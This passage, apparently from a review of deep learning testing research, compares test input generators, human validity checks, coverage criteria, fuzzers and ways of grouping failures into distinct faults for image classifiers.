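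The automatic validators accepted 84% of the images. The human judgments work out to these counts:

| Task | Reported failures | Both people agreed on validity | Valid | Valid, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 500 | 478 | 459 | 362 |
| House numbers | 500 | 366 | 296 | 114 |
| ImageNet | 80 | 70 | 64 | 61 |

People confirmed about half of the 1,080 reported failures. For house numbers, an average of only 38% of the valid images kept their label. The true number of failures is probably somewhat higher than the number confirmed, because some of the disputed images may be valid and a network can misread an image whose label has changed.

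The best tool depends on which question the tester asks. These are the results for house numbers:

| Tool | Valid, by SelfOracle | Valid, by people | Labels kept among valid images | Valid with label kept, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 99% | 77% | 79% | 41 |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 96% | 50% | 35 |
| Feature Perturbations | 100% | 81% | 46% | 28 |
| SINVAD | 100% | 90% | 9% | 6 |
| DeepJanus | 1% | 61% | 9% | 4 |

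SINVAD tied for first place for validity when the automatic validator judged the images and came second when people did, but only six of its 100 images were valid 5s that the network misread. It made convincing house numbers that showed digits other than 5. DeepXplore produced more invalid images than SINVAD but nearly seven times as many confirmed failures.

The order changes again for handwritten digits. DLFuzz leads with 98 out of 100, followed by DeepJanus with 89, DeepXplore with 69, SINVAD with 56 and Feature Perturbations with 50. DeepJanus does well here because curves are a good model of pen strokes, but on house numbers it turns color photographs into black and white outlines.

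The house-number results may make the tools look worse than they are. Faint noise should rarely turn a 5 into another digit, yet half of DLFuzz's valid images no longer matched their labels. The photographs are only 32 pixels wide and sometimes include parts of neighboring digits, so people may have had trouble reading the originals too. Riccio and Tonella do not report how people labeled unaltered photographs, which would have separated mismatches caused by the tools from those caused by hard-to-read originals.

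### How well validators match people

The validators agreed with people 78% of the time, averaged over the tools and tasks. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but a program that accepted every image would have agreed with people 88% of the time, averaged the same way, because people judged most of the images valid.

The validators missed most of the 95 images that people rejected. DAIV caught 40 and SelfOracle caught 29. Most of the catches came from DeepJanus's house numbers, where the validators rejected almost everything, including 46 images that people accepted. Neither validator caught any of the 25 invalid images in the other two tasks. Across all tasks, DAIV also rejected more than 200 images that people considered valid, and SelfOracle rejected more than 100.

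These mistakes follow from how the validators work. Every handwritten digit in the training data has a completely black background, so a little gray noise makes an image unfamiliar to the validator even though people can still read the digit. ImageNet causes the opposite problem because it contains so many colors, textures and shapes that the autoencoder can rebuild almost any image from them, including patchworks that mean nothing to people.

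A validator can also learn from human judgments. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) uses active learning, in which a program selects images for people to label. It also compares 13 image measures, including an autoencoder's reconstruction error, with people's judgments of validity. Two people from outside the research team labeled the images in one of its datasets, which comes from industry.

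### Newer image generators

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) tested whether better image generators would solve the problem. It ran the same search with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative adversarial network (GAN) and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. A GAN's generator learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones.

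The search began with 100 seeds per generator and discarded those that the network already misclassified. It then mutated the latent vectors, the lists of numbers from which a generator makes its images, and favored images with a low value of

confidence in the expected label − highest confidence in any other label

A negative value means the network has changed its answer. The search stopped at the first image with a negative value or after 250 rounds, so each seed produced at most one reported failure. Two people then judged each image, and 364 people took part in total.

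The table gives results for the larger of two mutation sizes. Each cell shows the number of misclassified images, then how many of those were valid, then how many of the valid ones kept their label.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 → 73 → 36 | 96 → 67 → 42 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
| House numbers | 66 → 26 → 8 | 83 → 30 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 39 → 12 → 4 | 69 → 22 → 5 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
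| ImageNet, teddy bears | 14 → 14 → 9 | 85 → 71 → 23 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 25 → 20 → 15 | 99 → 86 → 44 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

Of the 1,104 reported failures, 687 were valid images and 363, about one in three, also kept their label. These are low estimates, because images the two people disagreed about were not counted as valid.

The diffusion model was the best of the three on photographs of objects and the worst on digits. People accepted all 73 of its pizza images as valid and still saw a pizza in 63 of them. On house numbers, only four of the 95 reported failures remained after people checked them. Stable Diffusion was trained mainly on larger color pictures, and Maryam and colleagues suggest that small, simple images give it too little information.

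Larger mutations found failures faster, and Maryam and colleagues see no clear evidence that they made images less valid or changed more labels. Across all tasks, larger mutations raised the number of valid images that kept their label from 271 to 363, but the share of reported failures made up of such images fell from 38% to 33%. For the diffusion model on house numbers, reported failures rose from 66 to 95 while valid images that kept their label fell from 15 to 4, so a tester who counted only reported failures would have chosen the worse setting.

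Some labels may have been wrong from the start. The autoencoder's seeds were real test images with known labels, but the GAN and the diffusion model generated seeds from a requested class. The only check was that the network under test classified each image as the requested class. If the generator produced a bad 7 and the network still classified it as a 7, the image became a seed.

The search also favors label changes. It looks for images that the network no longer puts in the seed's class, and a good network should stop classifying an image as a 5 when it no longer shows a 5. A more accurate network makes fewer real mistakes, so label changes may account for a larger share of its reported failures. This explanation fits an earlier human study of validity by Riccio and Tonella, which found that reported failures were more likely to be invalid when the network was good than when it was poor.

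More realistic images can still have the wrong labels. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* reports that people rated its images up to 90% more realistic than those of existing methods. But if a realistic image shows a different object from the one in its label, and the network identifies that object correctly, the reported error is a false alarm.

### High failure rates from black images

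Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, compared four tools on three datasets, with 1,000 correctly classified seeds from each. Two were DeepHunter and SINVAD. DeepFault changes images to activate neurons that it associates with errors, and AdvGAN trains a GAN to produce misleading changes. On ImageNet, the results were:

| Tool | Seeds with at least one reported failure | Distance from the original image |
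|---|---|---|
| SINVAD | 100% | 0.94 |
| DeepFault | 42.6% | 0.44 |
| DeepHunter | 34.0% | 0.22 |
| AdvGAN | 32.0% | 0.30 |

SINVAD's perfect score came from invalid images, some completely black. Its autoencoder did not work on large photographs. Riccio and Tonella replaced it with a stronger generator for ImageNet, but people still judged only 60% of the resulting images valid.

The distance in the table is LPIPS, which compares two images using the features that another network extracts from them. Mzoughi and colleagues treat a low distance as a sign of a natural image, and report that tools with higher failure rates generally produce less natural images. One exception is AdvGAN, which had both the highest failure rate (99.1%) and the lowest distance (0.12) on handwritten digits.

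A large LPIPS distance from the seed image can help identify a black image, but people still need to judge whether generated inputs are valid and correctly labeled. A good photograph of a different pizza may be far from the seed even though the label is still right, while a single extra stroke can turn a 5 into a 6 and leave the image close to the original.

### Keeping latent vectors near the average

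Image generators work best near the middle of their latent space, where they had the most practice during training. Merabishvili and colleagues tested whether staying closer to the middle makes better tests. Their method, truncation, moves each latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Setting ψ to 0.6 moves each number in the vector to 60% of its original distance from the average, while ψ = 1 changes nothing. The images become more typical and less varied at 0.6.

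The sample for each setting was 25 images that had changed the network's answer and passed an automatic similarity check. Two people judged whether each image was a valid example of the seed's class, so a "yes" means they considered the image valid and the seed's label still correct. The table shows the share of "yes" answers and the variety of the accepted images, measured as the average LPIPS distance between them.

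| ψ | Handwritten digits, accepted | Handwritten digits, variety | CIFAR-10, accepted | CIFAR-10, variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 44% | 0.194 | 52% | 0.424 |
| 0.9 | 48% | 0.224 | 52% | 0.404 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.215 | 64% | 0.400 |
| 0.7 | 56% | 0.190 | 60% | 0.406 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.152 | 68% | 0.383 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 0.143 | 64% | 0.338 |

Moderate truncation seems to help on both datasets, though it reduces variety somewhat. People accepted 92% of the clothing images even without truncation, so there was little room to improve. The best value of ψ is uncertain because the gap between 80% and 68% is only three images. The two people who judged the images knew which class to expect and settled disagreements by discussion, which may have made them more willing to accept an image than people who had to name the digit themselves.

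Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering ψ for each seed only as far as needed to make that seed usable. On handwritten digits, this gave 15 accepted images from 161 seeds, compared with 20 from 455 seeds at a fixed ψ of 0.6. One image that people could not accept at ψ = 1 became a recognizable digit at 0.55, and the network misclassified it.

### What small pixel changes gain and give up

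On some tasks, few methods do better than faint pixel changes at finding failures that people will confirm. People confirmed 98 of 100 failures on handwritten digits and 19 of 20 on ImageNet for DLFuzz, which makes such changes. For Feature Perturbations, they confirmed all 20 on ImageNet but only 50 of 100 on handwritten digits. Feature Perturbations limits the generator's internal values to those seen in training. SINVAD did not, and Riccio and Tonella think this is probably why it performed worse on the harder datasets.

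Pixel changes keep an image recognizable only if they stay small. DeepXplore's lighting changes turned some digits almost completely white or black. Riccio and Tonella recommend limiting the total distance from the seed, because even if each step is limited, many small steps can add up to an unrecognizable image.

The disadvantage is that the tests contain almost nothing new, so a tool like DLFuzz can't test how the network handles pizza toppings or lighting that are missing from the seeds. Generative models can produce such pictures, but someone then has to check what they show.

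Riccio and Tonella suggest combining the two methods. A generative model would produce new images, a validator would remove the invalid ones, and a pixel-changing tool would use the rest as seeds. The validators they tested miss most invalid images and don't check labels, so people would still need to check the new seeds. But they could check each seed once, rather than every failure that comes from it, as long as the later changes were too faint to alter what the image shows.

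## Does higher coverage mean more bugs found?

Checking generated images by eye is slow, so testers want to know which tests are useful before anyone looks at them. Coverage would help if tests that exercise more of a network's internal behavior also exposed more of its errors. The idea comes from ordinary software, where a test cannot reveal a fault in a line of code it never runs. The comparison is looser for neurons because, as Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) point out in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, a neuron can affect the network's answer without counting as covered. With a coverage threshold of 0.2, for instance, the seed (0.8, 0.3) in the running example does not cover the second neuron, but that neuron's output of 0.1 still lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.4.

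Testers use coverage in three ways, and each needs its own evidence. Coverage can guide a fuzzer, which keeps the mutated inputs that raise it. Testers can also use it to compare test sets, assuming that the set with higher coverage would reveal more errors. Finally, they can stop testing once coverage reaches a chosen level. Guo and colleagues describe all three uses but still list the relation between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

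### Raising coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, built test sets with different levels of neuron coverage and checked whether those with more coverage were better. They began with two standard adversarial attacks and added a term that rewards activity spread evenly over a layer's neurons:

quantity to minimize = attack's own objective + λ · Σ D(outputs of layer l, even spread)

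D measures how far the outputs are from an even spread, the sum runs over the chosen layers, and λ sets the weight of the new term. λ ranged from 0 to 100,000 in the experiments.

Harel-Canada and colleagues used 2,095 test sets for eight networks. Four of the networks classified handwritten digits, two classified small photographs and two steered cars. Each set had 100 images, drawn equally from all the classes. They calculated how coverage correlated with three properties of the sets: the share of images the network got wrong, how natural the images looked according to two automatic scores, and how evenly the network's outputs were spread over the labels. They counted a correlation in favor of neuron coverage only if it was at least 0.7.

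| Property | Correlations | Strong and positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images misclassified | 64 | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness | 64 | 1 | 44 |
| Evenness of the answers | 64 | 3 | 21 |

They conclude that higher coverage leads to fewer defects, but the correlations support a weaker claim. For seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold, the average correlation between coverage and misclassification was close to zero, between −0.08 and 0.10. For the eighth, it was −0.38.

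The attacks became less successful as λ rose, fooling the network on 65% of images when λ was 0, 53% when it was 1 and 35% when it was 100,000. But adding almost any second goal would probably make the attacks less successful, and the experiment did not test an unrelated one for comparison.

The results on naturalness and evenness are more damaging. In one pair of test sets, the set with coverage of 0.33 was visibly noisier than the set with 0.29. To see how coverage affects the network's answers, Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then labeled 45% of the altered images as 8. Images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so the search could raise coverage by making the images look more like an 8 to the network.

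Neuron coverage allows this because it counts each neuron separately and ignores combinations. Suppose one neuron responds to cars and another to stop signs. A single street scene with both objects covers both neurons, so a coverage-guided search is not steered toward testing a stop sign on an empty road. In the running example, the seed likewise covers both neurons but leaves three of the four activation patterns untested.

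Unlike many earlier comparisons, this experiment held the number of tests and the mix of classes fixed. But nobody checked whether the original labels still applied to the images, so the reported failures are unconfirmed. Harel-Canada and colleagues also analyzed test sets made with DeepXplore and DeepTest and found only one strong positive correlation. Many of the driving images in those sets had turned completely white but kept their original steering angles. The researchers warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though they don't call it useless.

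### Why coverage and failures can rise together

Adding a test can never lower neuron coverage or the number of failures found. If a network misclassifies 5% of ordinary images, 100 random images will contain about 5 failures and 1,000 will contain about 50, and the larger set will usually have higher coverage too. Coverage and failures will therefore rise together in a study that compares test sets of different sizes, even if coverage doesn't help identify which images are worth testing. Ma and colleagues' comparison of test sets with and without adversarial images has this weakness.

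Even when two test sets are the same size, the less varied one can add more coverage. Yuan and colleagues measured how much different test sets raised k-multisection coverage above the level reached by the training data, using a network for small photographs. The 10,000 standard test photographs added 8.5 percentage points, while 10,000 images made by adding faint noise to just 100 of those photographs added 27.0 points. With 100,000 noisy copies, the gain was 28.4 points.

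Altering an image can also raise coverage by itself. Yuan and colleagues altered 1,000 test images as an attack would, but without changing the labels the network gave them. These images reached 463 new intervals of the distance-based surprise measure, while the full set of 10,000 unaltered test images reached 146. A stronger alteration may raise coverage further and also change the label, in which case coverage and label changes rise together because the alteration causes both. It may also make the image invalid. Dola and colleagues found that invalid images often cover at least as much as valid ones, and a tool that relies on the seed's label will count many of them as failures.

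*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes the failures credited to high coverage mainly to the part of the search that looks for adversarial examples. In a preliminary study, adversarial examples appeared throughout the many small regions that finely divided criteria define, while natural images were very sparse. If adversarial examples exist almost everywhere, a tool that looks for them will find them whether or not it reaches new regions. DeepXplore's results are consistent with this, since its coverage term reduced the number of disagreements it found.

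### Measuring a whole layer

Yuan and colleagues accept much of the criticism of neuron coverage and blame the habit of treating each neuron separately. Their alternative, NLC, looks at how the outputs of a layer vary together. For a layer with m neurons,

NLC of the layer = (1 / m²) · Σ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

The sum runs over all pairs of neurons, and cov is the covariance, which is positive when two outputs tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. Each neuron is also paired with itself, which gives its variance. The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores.

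In the test with noisy copies, NLC ranked the image sets in the order Yuan and colleagues wanted. The standard photographs added 1.03 to coverage, the 100,000 copies added 0.47 and the 10,000 copies added 0.05.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, question that order. Noisy copies that look alike to people may be very different to a network, and a more varied test set does not necessarily reveal more faults. Yuan and colleagues had also assumed that altered images are weak tests if the network's label stays the same. To test this, Kim and colleagues made 101 versions of a network with deliberately added faults like those developers introduce by mistake. The ordinary test images detected 44 of the faulty versions, and altered images whose label had stayed the same detected 46. This difference is too small to show that the altered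 images are better, but it does not support the assumption that they are worse.

A more basic problem with the formula is that a better test set can get a lower score. Suppose two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, so the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the set still contains the original two. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any test that doesn't raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If 5 and −5 come first, all four tests count and the score is 62.5. If they come last, it stays at 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times and found differences of up to 10.4% between the highest and lowest scores. They also found that the last layer supplied over 89% of the total, so the score reflects little about the other layers, although the criterion was meant to give a layer-by-layer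 picture.

None of these criteria has been shown to rank test sets reliably by the faults they reveal. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing criteria on real or deliberately introduced faults, but no comprehensive collection of real faults exists yet. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) instead measure how diverse the test inputs are.

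### Coverage as a reason to stop

NLC has no maximum, and Yuan and colleagues advise developers to raise it as high as they can. As Kim and colleagues object, this gives developers no guidance on what level is high enough to stop.

Neuron coverage can reach its maximum far too early. On one of Yuan and colleagues' networks, the training images alone gave 100% coverage at a threshold of 0.2, so a project aiming for full coverage would have met its target before writing any tests. Zhang and Sui's fuzzers all reached 100% on traffic signs, although some reported far more failures than others.

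Full coverage doesn't prove an ordinary program correct either, but a developer can read an untested line and work out what input would reach it. An uncovered neuron is much harder to act on. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars. A developer who found it uncovered would not know which kind of picture was missing.

### Coverage as a guide to search

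The best-supported use of coverage is to guide a search, mainly by helping choose which mutated images to keep. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested a different use, altering images to raise coverage.

Yuan and colleagues ran a fuzzer with 1,000 seeds for up to 10,000 rounds or six hours. It kept a mutated image if the image passed DeepHunter's pixel limits and increased coverage under the chosen criterion. They compared this with a random run that kept every mutated image without applying the limits. Kim and colleagues, who criticize the rest of the evaluation, call this part properly designed.

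In *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing* (2024), Huang, Sun and colleagues repeated the set-up with three networks on each of four datasets and added their own method, NSGen. They also ran a version that required every method to produce 1,000 images. The table shows the results for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10.

| Guide | Yuan and colleagues: failures / images kept | Huang and colleagues: failures / images kept | Huang and colleagues: failures in 1,000 images |
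|---|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 4,730 / 10,000 | – | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 1,252 / 1,897 | 564 |
| k-multisection coverage | 0 / 0 | 5,157 / 9,889 | 334 |
| Distance-based surprise | 743 / 889 | 877 / 888 | 957 |
| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 5,010 / 10,000 | 330 |
| NSGen | – | 8,075 / 10,000 | 800 |

The ranking of coverage criteria depends on whether the number of images is fixed. In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, NLC found more failures than neuron coverage in all 12 combinations of network and dataset, but it found fewer in all 12 when each criterion had 1,000 images. NLC led in the main experiment because it kept far more images, though a smaller share of them were failures.

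If people have to check every image, a tester should care about the share that are failures. By that measure, neuron coverage did better than the random run in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, where 59% of the images it kept were failures, compared with 47% for the random run. If checking takes little work, the total matters more, and the random run found over four times as many failures as neuron coverage did. That larger total fits DeepHunter's suggestion that a fuzzer benefits mainly from keeping partly changed images and changing them further.

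The two experiments also produced different results. With k-multisection coverage, the fuzzer kept no images in one and nearly 10,000 in the other. Huang and colleagues estimated each neuron's normal range from only 1,000 training images, which may explain part of the difference. NLC's total was 8,716 in the earlier experiment but 5,010 in theirs, only slightly above the earlier experiment's random run. Huang and colleagues did not include a random run, so it is unclear how much NLC helped in their experiment.

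Neither team had people check whether the failing images were valid and still matched their labels. The pixel limits are loose, since an image passes if every pixel changes by less than 40% of its range, however many pixels change. The lack of human checking matters most for surprise, which had the highest share of failures in Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results. Surprise favors images unlike the training data, and both teams warn that such images can look unnatural.

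NSGen replaces coverage with a comparison between each mutated image and the image it came from. It works as follows:

1. A captioning network writes a short description, such as "beak", of what activates each neuron most.
2. For each image, NSGen picks the neuron that contributed most to the network's answer in each of several layers.
3. It puts the network's predicted label and the descriptions of those neurons into a sentence of the form "a photo of … with …".
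4. A language model turns the sentences for the two images into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are.
5. NSGen keeps the mutated image if the similarity is below a threshold, which is 0.81 for CIFAR-10.

When each method had 1,000 images, NSGen found more failures than any other on the three harder datasets. In the main experiment, it found 21% to 61% more failures than NLC.

These results are weaker evidence about internal behavior than they seem, because the sentence contains the predicted label. A mutation that changes the label also changes the sentence, which makes NSGen more likely to keep the image. NSGen therefore partly selects for the label changes that it counts as failures. Huang and colleagues also compared the chosen neurons directly, without the sentences. On another CIFAR-10 network, this reduced the number of failures from 8,393 to 4,923, slightly below NLC's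 5,344. Because the change removed both the neuron descriptions and, apparently, the label, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

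## From many failures to distinct faults

NSGen and the other fuzzers each reported thousands of failures, but a developer repairing a network needs to know how many causes those failures have. There may be only a few, especially when many failures come from the same seed, as they did in Zhang and Sui's tests on traffic signs.

In the running example, a single cause can produce failures for as long as a fuzzer runs. Suppose the true rule is that an input belongs to A whenever x1 is greater than x2. The network then wrongly answers B wherever x2 is at least 0.5 and x1 is greater than x2. If both inputs range from 0 to 1, this region is an eighth of all possible inputs. Changing the second neuron's weight in the score from −1 to 0 repairs all these failures, because the score is then h1, which is positive exactly when x1 is greater than x2. A developer could also blame the training set, which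 has no examples from that region, and add some.

### Crashes and bugs in ordinary software

Ordinary fuzzing has the same problem, but researchers can measure it there because developers eventually fix the bugs. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) treat two crashing inputs as the same bug if one minimal fix stops both crashes. They fuzzed an old version of the program cxxfilt with two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs. They then ran every input on 812 later versions of the program and found that nine fixes accounted for nearly all the crashes.

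AFL had already labeled each of these inputs a "unique" crash. It applies that label when a crashing run takes a step between two pieces of code that no earlier crash took, or skips a step that all earlier crashes took. A program can reach the same bug by many routes, so AFL can label thousands of crashes from one bug as unique.

Stack hashes are a better filter. When a program crashes, it leaves a list of the functions it was running, and the tester treats crashes with the same top few entries as one bug. Using the top three entries, Klees and colleagues still got 595 hashes for the nine bugs. The table shows five of the nine bugs.

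| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes |
|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 |
| H | 568 | 1 |
| G | 2 | 2 |

Stack hashes can also hide bugs. About 16% of the hashes belonged to more than one bug, so a tester who kept a single input per hash could throw away the only evidence of a rare one. Both hashes for bug G also matched other crashes.

Counting crashes can also mislead comparisons between tools. AFLFast found far more "unique" crashes than AFL but only slightly more bugs per run, and that second difference was not statistically significant. Stack hashing remains imprecise. *GPTrace* (2025) found that a tool based on it splits one bug into several when the crashes' lists of functions differ even slightly.

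### Grouping failures that look alike

A trained network has no history of small fixes to check failures against. Testers instead sort the failures into groups of similar inputs and count each group as one fault. Aghababaeyan and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Run the network on its training and test images and collect those it misclassifies.
2. Describe each image by 512 features from another network, VGG16, and add the correct label and the label the network gave.
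3. Compress these 514 numbers into fewer, keeping similar images close together.
4. Find the dense groups, called clusters, and discard images that belong to none.

The results for six networks were:

| Network | Images | Failures | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | Handwritten digits | 9,270 | 85 |
| LeNet-1 | Handwritten digits | 11,296 | 137 |
| LeNet-4 | Clothing | 6,793 | 141 |
| 12-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 2,880 | 187 |
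| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 3,575 | 177 |
| LeNet-5 | House numbers | 3,160 | 147 |

The network with the fewest failures had the most clusters. Counting clusters instead of failures also changed which test sets looked good. In preliminary experiments, neither a test set's diversity nor its coverage correlated significantly with its share of failures. But for four of the networks, the correlation between one measure of diversity and the number of clusters a test set reached was 0.25 to 0.39. For neuron coverage, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.29.

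Researchers disagree about whether to count failures or distinct faults. *DeepGD* (2023) calls failure rates "highly misleading" for comparing test sets, and *TEASMA* (2023) points out that two sets with equally many failures can expose different numbers of faults. *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that the aim of testing a network is to find misclassified inputs, so a search should target inputs likely to be misclassified rather than seek variety. A developer with time to look at twenty failures would probably prefer that they reveal twenty different problems, but clustering failures helps with that only if the clusters correspond to faults.

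Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked this by adding 85% of a cluster to the training data, retraining the network, and testing it on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters. For the ten largest clusters, the 12-layer network then got 67% of the held-back images right, compared with 28% of images in other clusters. For ResNet20, the figures were 69% and 30%.

The gap suggests that images in a cluster have something in common that retraining can address. But the clusters partly reflect the labels, so many may each contain one kind of mistake, such as cats classified as dogs. Training on some of those images should help with the rest even if the network misclassified them for several reasons. The number of clusters also depends on settings such as the minimum cluster size, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues describe their count as an approximation.

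*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) introduces HUDD, a tool that groups failures by what happened inside the network. HUDD works backward from the output to calculate how much each neuron contributed to it, then groups images with similar contributions in a chosen layer. One of the networks tested uses a picture of an eye to work out where a driver is looking. HUDD sorted that network's 5,371 failures into 16 clusters, so an engineer who looked at five images from each cluster would see only 80.

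A simulator had drawn the pictures for this network and for two others, which detect drowsiness and the position of the head. Fahmy and colleagues therefore knew settings such as the angle of the gaze and how far the eye was open. They listed values likely to cause trouble and checked whether the images in each cluster had similar settings close to one of those values. They did in 87% of the gaze clusters, 57% of the drowsiness clusters and 88% of the head-position clusters. In the two remaining head-position clusters, the faces showed white teeth, which the training images did not, and a developer can name and repair that fault. Other clusters are harder to interpret, because some of the risky gaze angles lie on the border between two labels, such as "top left" and "top center", where even a good network will make mistakes.

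Clustering can also miss a known fault. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) added failures with known causes, such as a hand covering a person's mouth, and checked whether each cluster contained only one cause. Some methods instead grouped images by problems the network already had, such as with images close to the border between two classes.

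### Planting faults on purpose

Another way to get a reliable count of faults is to create them. A researcher damages the training data or the training program, trains a network with it, and checks whether this network and the original give different results on a test set. This is called mutation testing, although it changes the network, not the test inputs.

DeepCrime, a tool by Humbatova and colleagues, plants faults before training. Its 24 kinds of fault come from 793 real ones, according to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024). The tool can mislabel or delete some training images, lower the learning rate, or remove an activation function. Training is partly random, so DeepCrime trains several copies of each version to separate the effect of the fault from chance. *DeepMetis* (2021) generates new tests to detect planted faults that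 the existing tests miss.

Planted faults are useful only if they behave like real ones. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, compared them with 86 real faults. They trained five copies of the correct network, five with a real fault and five with a planted one. For each test t, p(t) is the share of copies with the planted fault that get t wrong when the matching correct copy gets it right, and r(t) is the same share for the real fault. They then calculated

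coupling = Σ min(p(t), r(t)) / Σ p(t)

similarity = Σ min(p(t), r(t)) / Σ max(p(t), r(t))

Suppose three tests give p = 1, 0.6 and 0, and r = 0.8, 0.6 and 1. Coupling is 1.4 / 1.6, or about 0.88, because the tests that detect the planted fault nearly always detect the real one too. Similarity is 1.4 / 2.6, or about 0.54, because the real fault also causes failures on the third test.

On both measures, DeepCrime's faults resembled real ones more closely than those of DeepMutation++, which alters networks after training, for example by adding noise to their weights. DeepCrime's disadvantage is that it has to train every faulty network, which took days for some of the programs.

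With planted faults, a tester knows how many a test set detected and how many it missed. But the tester can't tell from this how many faults the original network has, or which of them caused a particular failure.

### Faults that developers reported

Catalogues of real faults start from developers' accounts. Humbatova and colleagues analyzed 1,059 posts and issues from Stack Overflow and GitHub, interviewed 20 developers, and sorted the faults they found into 92 types. Of the 86 faults Ahmed and colleagues used, 34 involved training settings such as the learning rate, 33 involved activation functions, and 20 involved the quality of the training data. Some faults fell under several types.

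Catalogued faults are often not the kind a fuzzer is meant to find. In one Stack Overflow post, a developer's digit classifier was only 10% accurate. The developer had apparently rescaled the training labels instead of the test images, and correcting this raised accuracy to 95%. An ordinary accuracy check reveals such a fault. Fuzzers usually test networks that already do well on ordinary images, and these networks' failures may not come from any mistake in the code or settings. A catalogue can show that developers really run into a suspected cause, but it can't link a misread image to one of its entries.

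Collections of faults that researchers can rerun are also less realistic than they seem. Jahangirova and colleagues checked 305 faults from five collections against the original reports. They required the faulty code, the fix and the training data to match the report, and the data to be realistic. Only 47 faults (15.4%) met all four conditions. In one case, a developer had posted a question about a network that predicts how toxic chemicals are. The collection didn't include the developer's data, so its creators arranged the list of correct answers shown in the post into eight columns and trained the network on that.

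Jahangirova and colleagues tried to reproduce 90 faults and succeeded with 49, after relaxing the conditions on data for one type of fault that does not depend on data. Their findings also weaken the evidence for planted faults, because 67 of the 86 faults in Ahmed and colleagues' comparison come from three of the same collections. Ahmed and colleagues checked that they could run each fault, but that doesn't show that the fault matches what the developer reported.

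### FuzzInsight: 1.5 million failures

Researchers often treat an improvement after retraining as evidence that the failures were worth finding. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) did this on a large scale in *FuzzInsight*. They combined seven coverage criteria, three rules for choosing seeds and four sets of images, and ran each of the 84 resulting configurations for 15,000 rounds.

The criteria were neuron, k-multisection and boundary coverage, three versions of surprise, and the distance of inputs from the center of their class in the network's last layer. The seeds were all the test images that the network classified correctly. The fuzzer changed their brightness or contrast, or added effects such as fog, rain and blur. As in DeepHunter, a change in the predicted label counted as a failure. Vekariya and colleagues left out the usual limits on pixel changes because fog and blur affect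 the whole picture. Without those limits, it is less certain that the original label still applies to every changed image.

The choice of criterion greatly changed the running time but had little effect on the results. Runs guided by distance from the class center took about two hours on average, while those guided by k-multisection coverage took more than 52. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the faster runs even reached higher k-multisection coverage (79.8%) than the runs guided by it (75.8%).

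The rule for choosing seeds mattered more. TensorFuzz's rule, which favors the newest images, found failures from 7% of the available seeds, compared with 65% for DeepHunter's rule and 78% for a new rule that stops using a seed after 100 mutations.

Vekariya and colleagues then retrained each network on the failures found with one criterion and tested it on those found with the others. The table gives the averages.

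| Images | Accuracy on original test images | Failing inputs | Accuracy on held-out failures, before | Accuracy on held-out failures, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.98% | 163,327 | 2.66% | 89.44% |
| House numbers | 92.83% | 261,509 | 7.12% | 68.63% |
| Traffic signs | 99.69% | 190,984 | 1.13% | 77.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.00% | 923,289 | 0.39% | 85.44% |
| All four | – | 1,539,109 | 2.82% | 80.36% |

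Accuracy on the original test images fell by an average of only 0.37 percentage points after retraining.

The rise from 2.82% to 80.36% looks large partly because the collection included only images the network had misclassified, so accuracy had to start near zero. Some of these images probably lie so near the border between two labels that almost any retraining would change the answer. In Aghababaeyan and colleagues' experiment, retraining on one cluster also corrected 28% to 30% of the images in other clusters, which gives an idea of how large this effect could be. To find out how much of the rise came from training on the failing images, Vekariya and colleagues would have needed to retrain a network without them and test it on the same failures.

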